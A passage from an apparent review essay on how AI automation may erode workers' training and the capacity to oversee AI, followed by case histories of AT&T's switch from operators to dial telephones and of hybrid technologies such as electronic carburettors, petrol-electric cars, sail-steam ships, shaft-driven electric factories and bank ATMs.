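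Firms have little reason to avoid the trap. In the numerical example, their profits are almost the same in both economies, while a new worker can expect to be far better off in the high-learning one. The skill is useful throughout an industry, so much of the benefit of training goes to other employers, and each firm is too small to affect how quickly the industry's workers learn. Workers can't solve the problem individually either. A trainee might accept £2,000 a year less in pay to keep a task that teaches her something, but the firm makes one decision for hundreds of trainees and won't change it for her.

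Because firms ignore learning, they automate too many tasks and create too few new ones. A tax on AI would reduce automation but also make it more expensive to create tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore pair a tax on the profits from automated tasks with a subsidy for spending on new ones, at the same rate, which depends on how much the learning is worth. If it is worth enough that a planner deciding whether to automate would treat workers as costing 10% less than their wages, the tax and the subsidy would both be about 27%, given the strength of demand in the numerical example.

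This would be hard to administer. A law firm might use one AI subscription both to review contracts and to develop a new service, and it would have an incentive to tell the tax office that most of the use was for the new service.

### Where the market goes wrong, if it does

Other economists also worry about the supply of experts but identify different causes. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down and novices learn by working beside an expert. In the model, each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for, so the results depend on which novices work for which experts.

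Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each expert needs four novices. Only a quarter of experts can then find staff, and competition ensures that they are the best quarter. If machines take over half of the novices' work, each expert needs only two novices, so half of all experts can find staff. Output rises immediately, but many novices now learn from less skilled experts. They pass on less when they become experts themselves, and growth slows. A count of entry-level jobs would not show this loss of learning, because every novice still has a job.

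In Ide's model, the market fails because novices can't pay for a better teacher. They have no savings, a bank can't repossess know-how if they default on a loan, and wages can't fall below zero. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. But automation can also improve training if it saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and need more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, though he notes there is little direct evidence on who now learns from whom.

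Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, examine a similar bargain within a single firm. A junior pays for training by doing menial work for less than it is worth. AI now does much of that work, but it also makes a fully trained person more productive. If a trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI, the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI may end it altogether.

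For example, suppose AI alone produces legal work worth £40,000 a year and a trained lawyer with AI produces £120,000. The ratio is 3, so the career is safe. If AI alone improves to £60,000 and the lawyer with AI to £150,000, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the career is no longer guaranteed to be safe, even though the lawyer produces more than before.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo's summary that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". Juniors can't pay in cash or make a binding promise to pay later. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* adds that a rival can hire the junior away once someone else has paid for the training. But as Afrouzi and colleagues point out, the formal model includes no loss to anyone outside the bargain. In the model, a career ends because it is no longer worthwhile to the two parties.

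In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model how automating junior work can reduce the economy's long-run output without any market failure. People in the model can borrow freely and all markets are competitive, but automation lowers pay early in a career and raises it later, and people prefer to have money sooner.

With one choice of values in the wage formulas, a junior earns £40 and a senior £60 before automation. A machine that does junior work for 10% less lowers the junior's pay to £36 and raises the senior's to just over £64. Total pay over the career rises slightly, but the cut comes before the raise, so this career is worth less to a young person than before if interest over half a working life exceeds about 9%, as it usually would. Some people therefore choose work that needs no experience, and the economy ends up with fewer seniors. If the machine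 is much cheaper than a junior, the direct savings outweigh the loss from having fewer seniors.

The result is efficient in the economist's sense that no policy could help some people without hurting others. Workers who are already senior when the machine is introduced gain most, because they get the higher pay without first having worked for the lower pay. Later generations may all be worse off.

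Asriyan and colleagues also tested their mechanism on American industry. As they predicted, where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of the staff rose, and pay rose more steeply with age. However, robots in factories may be a poor guide to AI in offices.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models shared knowledge as a benefit that people receive without paying for it. For example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug to get her own system working again, but if she publishes the answer, she also helps every engineer who meets the bug later. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she is better off, but the public answer never appears.

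General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so a community that stops adding to it gradually loses it. In the model, advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is no use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. Very accurate AI can therefore lead to "knowledge collapse", where everyone gets accurate advice about their own case but lacks the general knowledge to use it.

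This trap arises only if a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%. If effort is less responsive, a community that starts with some knowledge keeps some, though more accurate AI still leaves it with less. Beyond a certain accuracy, people are worse off overall. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider limiting how accurate AI advice may be. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agents while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. The cap would be hard to set because the best accuracy can be close to the level that causes collapse. In the model, it is more than 80% of that level when a very large community shares its knowledge and people's effort is responsive enough for collapse to be possible.

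*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how responsive effort is, that the remedy is politically infeasible, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. The last objection is the strongest, because Acemoglu and colleagues cite AI's contribution to protein design, and when they extend their model so that AI generates some general knowledge, the collapse is no longer complete. Both sides agree that better pooling of human knowledge would help.

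The models have different implications for policy. Loans for trainees would address the problem in Ide's model and in Garicano and Rayo's. They would do little in Afrouzi and colleagues' model, where one trainee's money can't change a firm's decision, and nothing for the engineer who has no reason to publish her answer. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, any policy that prevents the fall in output leaves some workers worse off.

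### Better machines and fewer people to judge them

The data models and the skill models describe two effects of the same hand-over. When the shop's clerks correct an agent's refunds, they supply data that help it do refunds alone. Once it does, new clerks no longer learn the business by handling refunds. The shop can thus reach full automation sooner but with weaker oversight, because fewer people are able to judge the agent's work.

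This conclusion needs several assumptions that the models don't share. Developers must be able to learn from the records of the work. The tasks that machines take over must teach people something; a trainee lawyer loses very little by no longer doing the photocopying, for example. People must also have no other good way to learn. Rayo thinks universities could teach general principles that would help graduates judge what AI produces. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes giving juniors a share of the work that AI can't yet do and having them do it unaided. This would lower the quality of the firm's work now, although the paper acknowledges that its model may overstate the loss.

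Finally, judging a machine's work must take the same skill as doing it. The models can't show whether it does, because none of them includes a reviewer who catches or misses a machine's error. In the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, managers use skill to create tasks, and in Ide's, experts use it to raise output. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, effort and knowledge make people's predictions more accurate. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) comes closer to modeling oversight, by treating society's capacity to check AI's output as a public good that shrinks as people hand over their thinking. But it assumes this relationship rather than estimating it, so a hospital or a shop can't use it to work out how much practice a reviewer needs.

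The Farboodi and Afrouzi models also each leave out the other's main process. Farboodi and colleagues hold workers' productivity constant, so the quality of the data doesn't change as automation proceeds. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, AI gets cheaper but doesn't learn from the people who work with it. If less skilled workers produce worse data, lost skill would slow automation as well as weaken oversight. A firm could then be stuck with AI that still needs checking and staff who lack the skill to check it.

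The two processes also run at different speeds. Developers can use this year's corrections in next year's software, but in Ide's model a shortage of good experts appears only when today's novices become the experts. For much of the hybrid stage, the people checking the AI's work will have learned the job before the AI arrived.

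## A historical case: how AT&T automated telephone switching, 1889 to 1978

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the American network, closed its last manual exchange in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why automation took nearly ninety years at a company that had ample capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. They attribute the early delay to how much of AT&T's business depended on its operators, and the later delay to the small size of many local markets. For part of that time AT&T also used several kinds of hybrid system that combined operators with machines, and these differed in how they affected the speed at which operators were replaced.

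### What an operator did

When a caller lifted the receiver, a lamp lit up on a switchboard at the local exchange. An operator plugged a cord into the socket for that line and asked for the number. If the other person's line was on the same switchboard, she plugged the other end of the cord into it. In a big city the call often had to go to another exchange, so she passed the number to a second operator there, who checked that the line was free and completed the connection. Lamps told the first operator when the callers had hung up. Craft, Morehouse and Charlesworth (1923) describe these steps in *Machine Switching Telephone System for Large Metropolitan Areas*. The first operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. At busy times she handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, and the second operator handled 800 to 1,000.

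*Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes how operators in the early decades also took messages, made wake-up calls, sent for the police and tried to find people around town who hadn't answered their telephones.

The work got harder as cities grew, because the number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. An area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its staff were operators.

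### From the first machine to the last switchboard

Strowger's company opened its first public exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Its customers were independent telephone companies that competed with AT&T, many of them in small towns. By 1910 about 200,000 Americans had automatic service, none of them through AT&T, according to *Only Connect*, a history of telephone exchanges.

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Machines took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install the machines in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of the network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, despite a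 slowdown in the Depression. Wartime copper shortages then temporarily halted new installations. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, served about 2,000 people.

### A task on which all the others depended

Connecting a call was harder to automate than such a narrow, repetitive task might seem, because AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, numbers, billing and customer service on the assumption that an operator would answer. Feigenbaum and Gross call such a task "integral", meaning it interacts with all the other tasks.

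Numbering was a less obvious problem. A New Yorker asked for a number by the name of the exchange and four digits, such as "Pennsylvania 5280", and a dial with ten holes could not send a name. Craft and colleagues point out that giving everyone a seven-digit number would have required AT&T to change every number in the area before opening its first machine exchange. Executives also doubted that customers could dial such long numbers reliably. In 1917 an AT&T employee, William Blauvelt, suggested printing letters beside the digits on the dial. Almost everyone kept their old number, because the directory could list "PENnsylvania 5280" and the customer could dial P, E, N and the four digits.

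Customers also had to learn to dial. AT&T taught them through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and in-person demonstrations. Some resented doing work that operators had done for them, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to place their calls. Exchanges needed new wiring, sometimes new buildings, and mechanics to maintain the machines. They also needed temporary operators for the months before the change, and new ways of handling emergencies and requests for information. Because machines replaced wages with capital costs, AT&T had to redo its accounts and ask regulators to approve new prices. Newspapers also reported the jobs lost in each town.

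Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. Each of the firm's activities combines the integral task with one task of its own. Automating either task reduces the activity's cost by *α*/2, but automating only one of them also adds *β*. If *β* is greater than *α*/2, automating the integral task alone loses money even if the machine is free.

For example, suppose an activity costs 85p by hand, automating a task saves 10p, and a mismatch costs 15p. Automating only the integral task raises the cost to 90p, while automating both tasks lowers it to 65p. But to get the lower cost throughout the business, the firm must buy a machine for every activity as well as one for the integral task. It may therefore wait for years and then automate everything together, much as in Gans and Goldfarb's bundled adoption. The model fits AT&T only loosely, because the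 company adapted its directories and customer training to the machines but did not automate either.

### Operators at the keys of a machine

AT&T's engineers at first thought semi-automatic switching, in which an operator takes the call and a machine connects it, was better than letting customers dial. Conklin (2008), in *Why the Bell System Opposed the Automatic Dial Telephone, Part I*, recounts a 1910 speech by John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, to European telephone engineers in Paris. Carty argued that dial systems made customers do the operator's work, cost too much and saved less labour than their supporters claimed. He preferred to have customers give the number to an operator, who would enter it into the machine. AT&T tried this within the headquarters of its manufacturing arm later that year and declared it a success. When AT&T bought independent companies that offered dial service,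 it usually replaced the machines with operators, until customers protested and cities such as Los Angeles made keeping the dials a condition of the sale.

The larger trial began in Newark, New Jersey, in 1915. AT&T eventually equipped three exchanges there with machines that operators controlled through numbered keys. In *Machine Switching for the Bell System*, Gherardi and Charlesworth (1920) explain that this arrangement let the company test the machinery without asking customers to do anything new. They say the trial proved that the system could meet all the essential needs of the largest cities, but they give no figures for speed, errors or labour saved. Both were senior AT&T engineers writing for the company's staff, so they had good reason to present the trial as a success.

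The Newark trial separated the risk of mechanical faults from the risk of customers' dialling mistakes. If AT&T had introduced the machines and the dials together, it might have struggled to tell the two apart. But the trial could not show whether customers in a big city would dial correctly, which was what worried the executives. A British account, *History of the Automatic Telephone System The First 20 Years*, says that engineers argued about this for a decade or more. The independents' customers had been dialling since the 1890s, but mostly in smaller places with shorter numbers.

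AT&T kept some semi-mechanical switchboards in its dial exchanges, for calls to the suburbs and other calls that still needed an operator. On a manual switchboard, the operator could see which line was calling because it ended in a socket in front of her. On the semi-mechanical ones, calls reached her through a machine without that information, and she had to ask callers for their numbers to bill them. AT&T therefore added a panel on which she could check the answer. The refund clerk who sees only an agent's summary has lost information in a similar way, but AT&T's engineers noticed the loss and designed a remedy.

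### Connecting old exchanges to new ones

A different kind of hybrid joined dial exchanges to manual ones. When a dial customer called someone on a manual exchange, the machine found a free line to that exchange and lit a lamp there. An operator pressed a key, read the number from a lighted display on her desk, which AT&T called a call indicator, and plugged in the call. If several calls arrived together, the equipment stored them and displayed them one at a time. When a manual customer called someone on a dial exchange, an operator keyed the number into the machine. Customers didn't need to know which kind of exchange they were calling.

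When Craft and colleagues wrote, the New York area had 158 central-office switchboards and 1.4 million telephones. They considered it impractical to convert a big city all at once, so AT&T installed machines where it needed extra capacity or where old equipment had worn out. Without a way to connect the machines to the manual switchboards, the first dial customers in New York could have called only one another. Call indicators provided that connection. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, this reduced *β*, the cost of a mismatch, and so made it worthwhile to automate one exchange at a time.

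### Why the delay lasted so long

Feigenbaum and Gross's evidence for organisational causes comes mostly from AT&T's archives, which document the limits of manual switching and the many changes that automation required. They also looked for signs of reorganisation in census records. They used about 26,000 newspaper pages and a company list to date the arrival of dial service in 688 cities, then compared the telephone workforce before and after its arrival in cities of up to 100,000 people.

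The number of operators fell by between a third and a half. (Feigenbaum and Gross say nearly 50%, but their estimate of −0.443 in natural logarithms is closer to 36%.) Exchanges also employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers. This is good evidence that removing operators changed much of the rest of the business, but weaker evidence that the need for those changes caused the thirty-year delay, because the census comparison begins after AT&T had solved most of the design problems. The early machines were also not good enough for large cities, and we can't tell from the archives how soon AT&T would have adopted a better one.

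The evidence on market size is stronger for the later delay. Of the fifty largest cities in the sample in 1910, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79% for the next fifty, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. Feigenbaum and Gross explain this by the cost of complexity. If operating costs depend on the number of possible connections, automating an exchange with 10,000 subscribers can save about a hundred times as much as automating one with 1,000, but the machine doesn't cost a hundred times as much. In 1940 more than 40% of Americans lived in rural areas, so AT&T had many small exchanges left to convert.

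The independents complicate this account because they automated small towns first. A very small exchange might be unable to afford an operator at night, so a machine could provide service that no operator was providing. Price reports that AT&T's companies sometimes used automatic equipment as a stopgap in small markets until there was enough business to justify an operator. Size therefore explains the order in which AT&T replaced its operators better than it explains where automatic switching was useful.

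Price thinks wage inflation during and after the First World War was probably the most important reason AT&T changed its mind, and *Only Connect* agrees. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, which they take as a sign of a tight labour market, did not automate sooner. But this doesn't rule out the wage explanation, because a nationwide rise in wages would have given AT&T a reason to automate everywhere.

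### Did the hybrids bring full automation sooner?

Call indicators almost certainly eased AT&T's path to full automation. They let AT&T start automating one part of a city while its other switchboards still had years of use left. They may also have made it easier to leave the last exchanges manual, since a manual exchange that could receive dialled calls did not delay automation elsewhere. But without call indicators, AT&T would have had to replace every switchboard in a big city at once, and it would probably have put that off for much longer.

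Semi-automatic switching is harder to judge. As long as Carty thought it the best arrangement, AT&T had little reason to prepare its customers for dialling. But Newark gave the company experience with the machines it later used for dial service, and AT&T was recommending dial for large cities within two years of the first trial. If the preference for semi-automatic switching delayed AT&T, it was probably by years rather than decades. Britain's first automatic exchange, opened in 1912, let customers dial for themselves, but the country didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976.

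The ordinary switchboard may have been the hybrid that did most to delay full automation. By the 1920s it had automatic ringing and lamp signals, and Craft and colleagues describe manual service as largely automatic except in name. Better equipment and procedures cut the average time to connect a local call in Chicago from 45 seconds in 1887 to 6.2 seconds in 1900. Across the industry, the number of employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had any dial telephones. Each improvement made operators more productive, which raised the standard a machine had to meet to be worth replacing them with. AI copilots could delay the adoption of AI agents in the same way, by making it cheaper to keep the people they assist.

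No company records show what AT&T would have done without these improvements. Worse manual service might have pushed the company to automate sooner, or it might have kept the network smaller and given AT&T less reason to automate.

### What happened to the operators

Craft and colleagues promised that no operator would lose her job to the machines, because the business was growing and the change would be gradual. The number of operators did keep rising, from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 at mid-century, as people made more of the calls that machines couldn't yet handle. But a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), followed women through successive censuses and found that ten years after their city changed to dial, former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have no job. Young women who entered the labour market later were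 as likely to be employed as before, because clerical and service jobs grew as operating jobs disappeared.

The operators who remained were older on average, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign that the remaining calls needed more experience. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the number of operators might soon stabilise, because she expected no machine to handle such varied calls in the foreseeable future. AT&T opened its first permanent electronic exchange the next year, and by 1984 only 40,000 operators were left.

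### What one regulated monopoly can show about AI

AT&T's experience shows that a firm may need decades to automate a simple task even when it has money, expertise and a working machine. State-run telephone services in Britain and Australia took about as long, and Australia closed its last manual exchange only in 1991, so the delay was not peculiar to AT&T or to American regulation. Regulation may even have encouraged automation, because AT&T could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. The effect of competition is less clear. Rivals might have forced AT&T to move faster, but they would also have divided the market into smaller networks, each with less to gain from automation.

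In some ways AT&T had an easier task than a company adopting AI today. It owned the telephones, printed the directories and assigned the numbers, so it could redesign all three to fit automatic switching. A hospital or a shop can't change its suppliers' software or its customers' habits.

In other ways AI should spread faster. AT&T had to teach millions of people to dial because its machines couldn't recognize speech, whereas a language model can read the same complaint that a clerk reads. A small firm can also rent the same model as a large one, without buying the equivalent of its own exchange. The long wait in small towns is therefore a poor guide to how long small firms will take to adopt AI, except where adapting the rest of the business is expensive.

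AT&T also replaced the operators' watchfulness with automatic test equipment. It tested the new exchanges under harsher conditions than they met in service and sounded an alarm when a part began to deteriorate, so that mechanics could repair it before calls failed. Callers could still dial zero for an operator, but if a part broke down, others of the same kind carried on its work instead of people taking it back. This was a reasonable way to supervise telephone switching, because engineers could specify exactly what a correct connection was and callers knew at once if they had reached the wrong person. Mistakes in handling customer complaints can go unreported, because a customer who gets her £30 refund has no reason to complain that nobody read the part about the smoke.

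## Industry histories: products and processes that mixed old and new technology

AT&T could spend decades on its hybrids because no competitor could hurry it. Carmakers, shipowners and factory owners had rivals, and business researchers disagree about whether hybrids helped them. The researchers disagree mostly about intergenerational hybrids, products that combine parts of an old technology with parts of its replacement. Studies of the car industry suggest that a firm can learn how to make the new technology by building a hybrid and still be late to sell the new technology.

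### Carburettors with electronic controls

A carburettor uses the air rushing into an engine to draw in fuel. Electronic fuel injection, which replaced it in new American cars during the 1980s and early 1990s, sprays the fuel in, and a computer sets the amount from sensor readings. During the changeover, many carmakers sold a hybrid, a carburettor with electronic controls that adjusted the mix of fuel and air as the engine ran.

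Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, studied every firm that made car carburettors, so their results don't depend on a choice of famous successes or failures. They found two benefits for firms that built hybrids of carburettors and fuel injection. Knowledge from fuel injection improved the products these firms were already selling, which Furr and Snow call a spillback. Firms with better-performing hybrids also went on to make better-performing fuel injection, which they call a spillforward.

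In a follow-up study, *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* (2024), Furr and Snow compared firms that built hybrids with firms that only improved their carburettors from 1979 to 1992. According to their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, the two strategies together slowed the switch to fuel injection by about 25%, or one year, and about 18% of car models kept carburettors for an extra year. Firms that only improved their carburettors ended up selling them to a small, specialised group of customers. Firms that built hybrids were more likely to survive and to switch successfully.

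Hybrids therefore seem to have delayed the industry's shift to the new technology while helping the firms that built them. The one-year figure covers both strategies, so the delay from hybrids alone was probably shorter. Similarly, an office that has worked with copilots may be better prepared for agents than one that hasn't, even if good copilots make offices in general slower to buy agents.

The two studies are somewhat at odds on one point. In the later one, hybrid makers improved their ordinary carburettors more slowly, although the hybrids themselves performed better. The benefit to the old technology may therefore have gone mainly into the hybrids rather than the carburettors these firms already made.

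Another possibility is that more capable firms built better hybrids. A carmaker with good electronics engineers would have made a good hybrid and a good injection system even if it learned nothing from the hybrid. Furr and Snow's *The Prius Approach* (2015), an article for managers, offers some evidence for learning. It reports that several carmakers bought electronic controls and added them to their carburettors, and that many of these firms struggled when they moved to fuel injection. They had a hybrid to sell but had skipped the development work they would have learned from. However, a carmaker with weak engineers is also more likely to buy the controls, so ability could explain this too. A stronger test would compare similar firms, some of which had to build a hybrid for an outside reason, such as a new exhaust rule that applied only to them.

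If learning is the right explanation, it is less encouraging for offices than it first appears, because most buy their copilots ready-made and the supplier may gain much of the learning.

### The case against hybrids

Suarez, Utterback and colleagues (2018) argue in *The hybrid trap* that hybrids usually lead established firms towards failure. They collected technical and sales data on every model introduced by the companies competing in the American car market from the mid-1990s to 2015, and interviewed people in the industry. In the article, they argue mainly from cases.

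They give two reasons why hybrids disappoint. First, a hybrid lets managers feel they have responded to the new technology while most of their effort still goes into the old one. Toyota's first Prius, for example, was mainly a petrol car, which ran on its battery only at low speeds and had no plug. Second, a hybrid needs parts from both technologies, so it tends to be heavier and more expensive, and it excels at neither.

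Their example from the 1960s is the portable radio. American firms answered Japanese transistor radios with sets that combined transistors with vacuum tubes, the older and larger component, and weighed twice as much. Because transistors need less power, the Japanese firms could also shrink the batteries, the speaker and the tuning parts. In Northeastern University's *Hybrid strategy leaves auto industry leaders playing catch-up, professor says*, Suarez says instead that the Americans replaced the tubes with transistors and left the rest of a bulky tabletop radio unchanged. In both versions, the American firms adopted the transistor but didn't use it to make a pocket-sized radio.

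Established carmakers focused on hybrids while Tesla, which sold only electric cars, spent years building production, a brand and a charging network. Toyota still sold no electric car in 2017. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, note that Tesla overtook Toyota as the world's most valuable carmaker in July 2020.

Suarez and colleagues know of Furr and Snow's earlier study and accept that a hybrid requires a firm to learn something. But they reply that established firms have to keep up with newcomers, and a newcomer that commits everything to the new technology usually moves faster than a firm that is still learning from its hybrid. They also describe a case in which the newcomer lost. The British company EMI launched the first CAT scanner in 1973, and within two or three years General Electric and others had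 rival machines, which they could sell through distribution and service networks that EMI lacked. Doctors could see at once that the scanner was better than an ordinary X-ray, so the established firms had no doubt that they should respond. The advantages of electric cars were less obvious to companies that made petrol ones.

The history of General Motors complicates the argument that hybrids draw companies away from fully electric cars. GM began leasing an all-electric car, the EV1, to customers in California in 1996, and withdrew it in 2002, in part because it threatened the petrol business. Its hybrid, the Chevrolet Volt, did not go on sale until December 2010, after the company had already turned away from electric cars. Reluctance to undercut its own business may have led GM both to withdraw the EV1 and to choose a hybrid later, and a rule against hybrids would not have removed that reluctance.

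HKU Business School's *Bridge or Trap?* summarises Suarez's later research on American car sales between 2009 and 2024. Established carmakers that invested in hybrids did worse in the market for electric cars. How much worse they did depended on the degree of hybridisation (roughly, how much of the car was electric) and on which customers the firm targeted. This is better evidence than a list of failures because it covers an industry over fifteen years, but it is still a correlation. A carmaker that expected electric cars to catch on slowly had good reason to invest in hybrids and spend less on electric models, so its expectations could explain both the hybrid investment and the weaker performance in electric cars.

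Toyota's poor sales of electric cars also do not mean that it has failed. In 2018 Suarez and colleagues wrote that hybrids never capture much of the market, and put their share of American sales at about 2%. By 2024 hybrids' share was roughly a tenth, more than that of cars that run only on batteries, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Toyota was still the world's largest carmaker by sales. Whether its hybrids were a mistake depends on how soon buyers give up petrol altogether, which was uncertain when Toyota chose to make them and remains so.

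### When a hybrid speeds up the change

The two research groups could both be right, because they measured different outcomes. Furr and Snow measured how well a firm's later products performed and whether the firm survived, while Suarez measured how much of the new market it won. A firm can learn to build an excellent electric car from its hybrids but start selling it after a competitor has already won the customers.

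*The hybrid dilemma* (Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi, 2025) separates these two effects by simulating petrol, hybrid and battery cars in the United States from 1985 to 2070. It uses equations that biologists developed for competing species. In their simplest form, a technology with *x*% of the market gains *ax* − *bx*² − *cxy* percentage points a year, where *y*% is a rival's share. The constants *a* and *b* describe how the technology would grow alone, and *c* describes the rival's effect on it. Suppose a car type has 10% of the market, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.01. Alone, it gains two percentage points a year. If a rival has 5% and *c* is 0.02, the gain falls to one point. If *c* is −0.02, meaning the rival helps, the gain rises to three.

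Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi applies such equations to patents, publications and investment as well as sales. In the simulation, hybrids mainly helped the technical development of battery cars, which use similar batteries, motors and control systems, but they could slow the transition in the market. The transition was fastest with direct support for battery cars, measures that made petrol cars less attractive, and no intervention on hybrids. Much of this depends on assumptions about the coming decades, but evidence from real firms fits the finding that hybrids help battery cars technically and can delay them commercially.

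The same paper describes an earlier simulation by Pretorius and colleagues, in which the market moved fully to the new technology only if the hybrid took customers from the old technology and then lost them to the new one. If the old technology lost no customers to the hybrid, the market swung back and forth. A copilot that an office adds without replacing any of its existing procedures resembles the second case.

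*Blocking and Bridging*, a 2017 paper that also uses simulation, compares firms that build a hybrid to hold off the new technology with firms that build one to reach it. Both strategies work only if the hybrid appears early. How close the hybrid should be to the new technology depends on how quickly knowledge spreads inside the firm and to its rivals. If competitors learn as much from the hybrid as its maker does, the maker gains less of a head start. Managers can rarely measure these rates in advance, which the paper suggests may be why successful hybrids are uncommon.

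Blocking can work for much longer than it did for carburettors. *The Prius Approach* describes how gas companies borrowed the idea of the filament from Edison's electric bulb, made gas lamps five times as efficient, and kept Edison's company from making a profit for twelve years. In typesetting, a 1947 machine that photographed letters but otherwise worked much like the old metal-casting machines helped the older method dominate for another 25 years. The machine's makers learned about photography in the meantime. By contrast, Kodak's APS film, which recorded digital information on ordinary film, extended the film business only briefly and taught its makers little about digital cameras.

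Furr and Snow warn that managers can become as attached to a hybrid as they were to the original product. Suarez concedes in the Northeastern interview that some hybrids make sense. In practice, they disagree about how often managers use the time a hybrid gives them.

### Ships with sails and engines

The hybrids in offices are ways of working rather than products for sale, so changes inside ships, factories and banks may be closer parallels.

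Early ocean steamships carried a full set of sails. Their engines burned so much coal that fuel took up space the owner could have sold for cargo. Sails saved coal when the wind was right and got the ship home if the engine broke down. As engines became more efficient, steam took over the short routes first, then longer ones. By the mid-1880s, nearly fifty years after regular Atlantic steam crossings began, steamships made up most of British merchant tonnage. Sailing ships still carried bulk cargoes such as grain and nitrates into the twentieth century, and some carried coal to the ports where steamships refuelled.

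W. H. Ward claimed in 1967 that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after steam arrived than in the previous three hundred. Business writers have since used the term "sailing ship effect" for any case where an old technology improves because a new one threatens it. If the effect is real, these improvements can delay adoption of the new technology.

The "sailing ship effect" is the idea that competition from a new technology spurs improvements in the old one. Historians have found little support for it in the case of sailing ships. John Howells argued in 2002 that the effect is much rarer than people suppose, and Sandro Mendonça concluded in 2013 that the sailing ship's main improvements came before steam was a serious rival. Shipbuilders had other reasons to improve their ships, such as cheaper iron and competition from other sailing ships.

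Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a response to a new technology, since owners of the old one may try harder to improve it or may borrow from the new one. Late sailing ships borrowed from steam, and many used small steam engines to hoist sails and cargo, which let them sail with fewer men. Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi's simulation supports both responses for cars. The carburettor offers clearer evidence than ships do of improvement under threat. Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, found a "last gasp" of unexpectedly fast improvement across the carburettor industry over twenty years. AT&T's manual switchboards also improved greatly, but mostly before the company faced any need to replace them, so they are weaker evidence of this, as sailing ships are.

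### Electric motors on old shafts

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, usually below the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shaft to every machine. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and the building had to be strong enough to support it. Owners arranged their machines by how much power each one needed and how near the shaft it had to be.

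Warren Devine's 1983 history *From Shafts to Wires* traces how factories switched to electric power in stages. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. Then they used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping others, and use lighter single-storey buildings. Removing the shafts also made room for overhead cranes and better lighting.

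The economist Paul David linked these stages to productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and slightly more than half by about 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose sharply. David calculated that growth in motor capacity could account for about half of the increase in the 1920s, although this statistical link may also reflect other changes that came with new factories.

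Keeping the shafts could make sense. An owner with a sound building could buy one motor and start saving immediately, while a new factory cost far more and small motors were expensive at first. The hybrid let firms get used to electricity at low risk, but it also made the old building worth keeping for longer. David thought much of the delay came from the durability of existing factories, which would have slowed the change even without motors on the old shafts.

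Early productivity figures for electric factories were weak and a poor guide to later ones, as in Trammell's model of workflows. An economist who studied these factories in 1905 would have found small savings in fuel and upkeep, and might have concluded that electricity didn't matter much.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines do one part of a bank teller's job, counting out money. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s, but the number of tellers did not fall. James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) attributes this to the machines making branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but the number of urban branches rose 43%. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93, so the added branches offset most of the drop in tellers per branch. Tellers also spent less time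 handling cash and more time selling loans and other services.

Banks expanded partly because branches were cheap and partly because states, and then Congress in 1994, removed rules that had stopped them from opening branches across state lines. Without that change, more tellers might have lost their jobs to ATMs.

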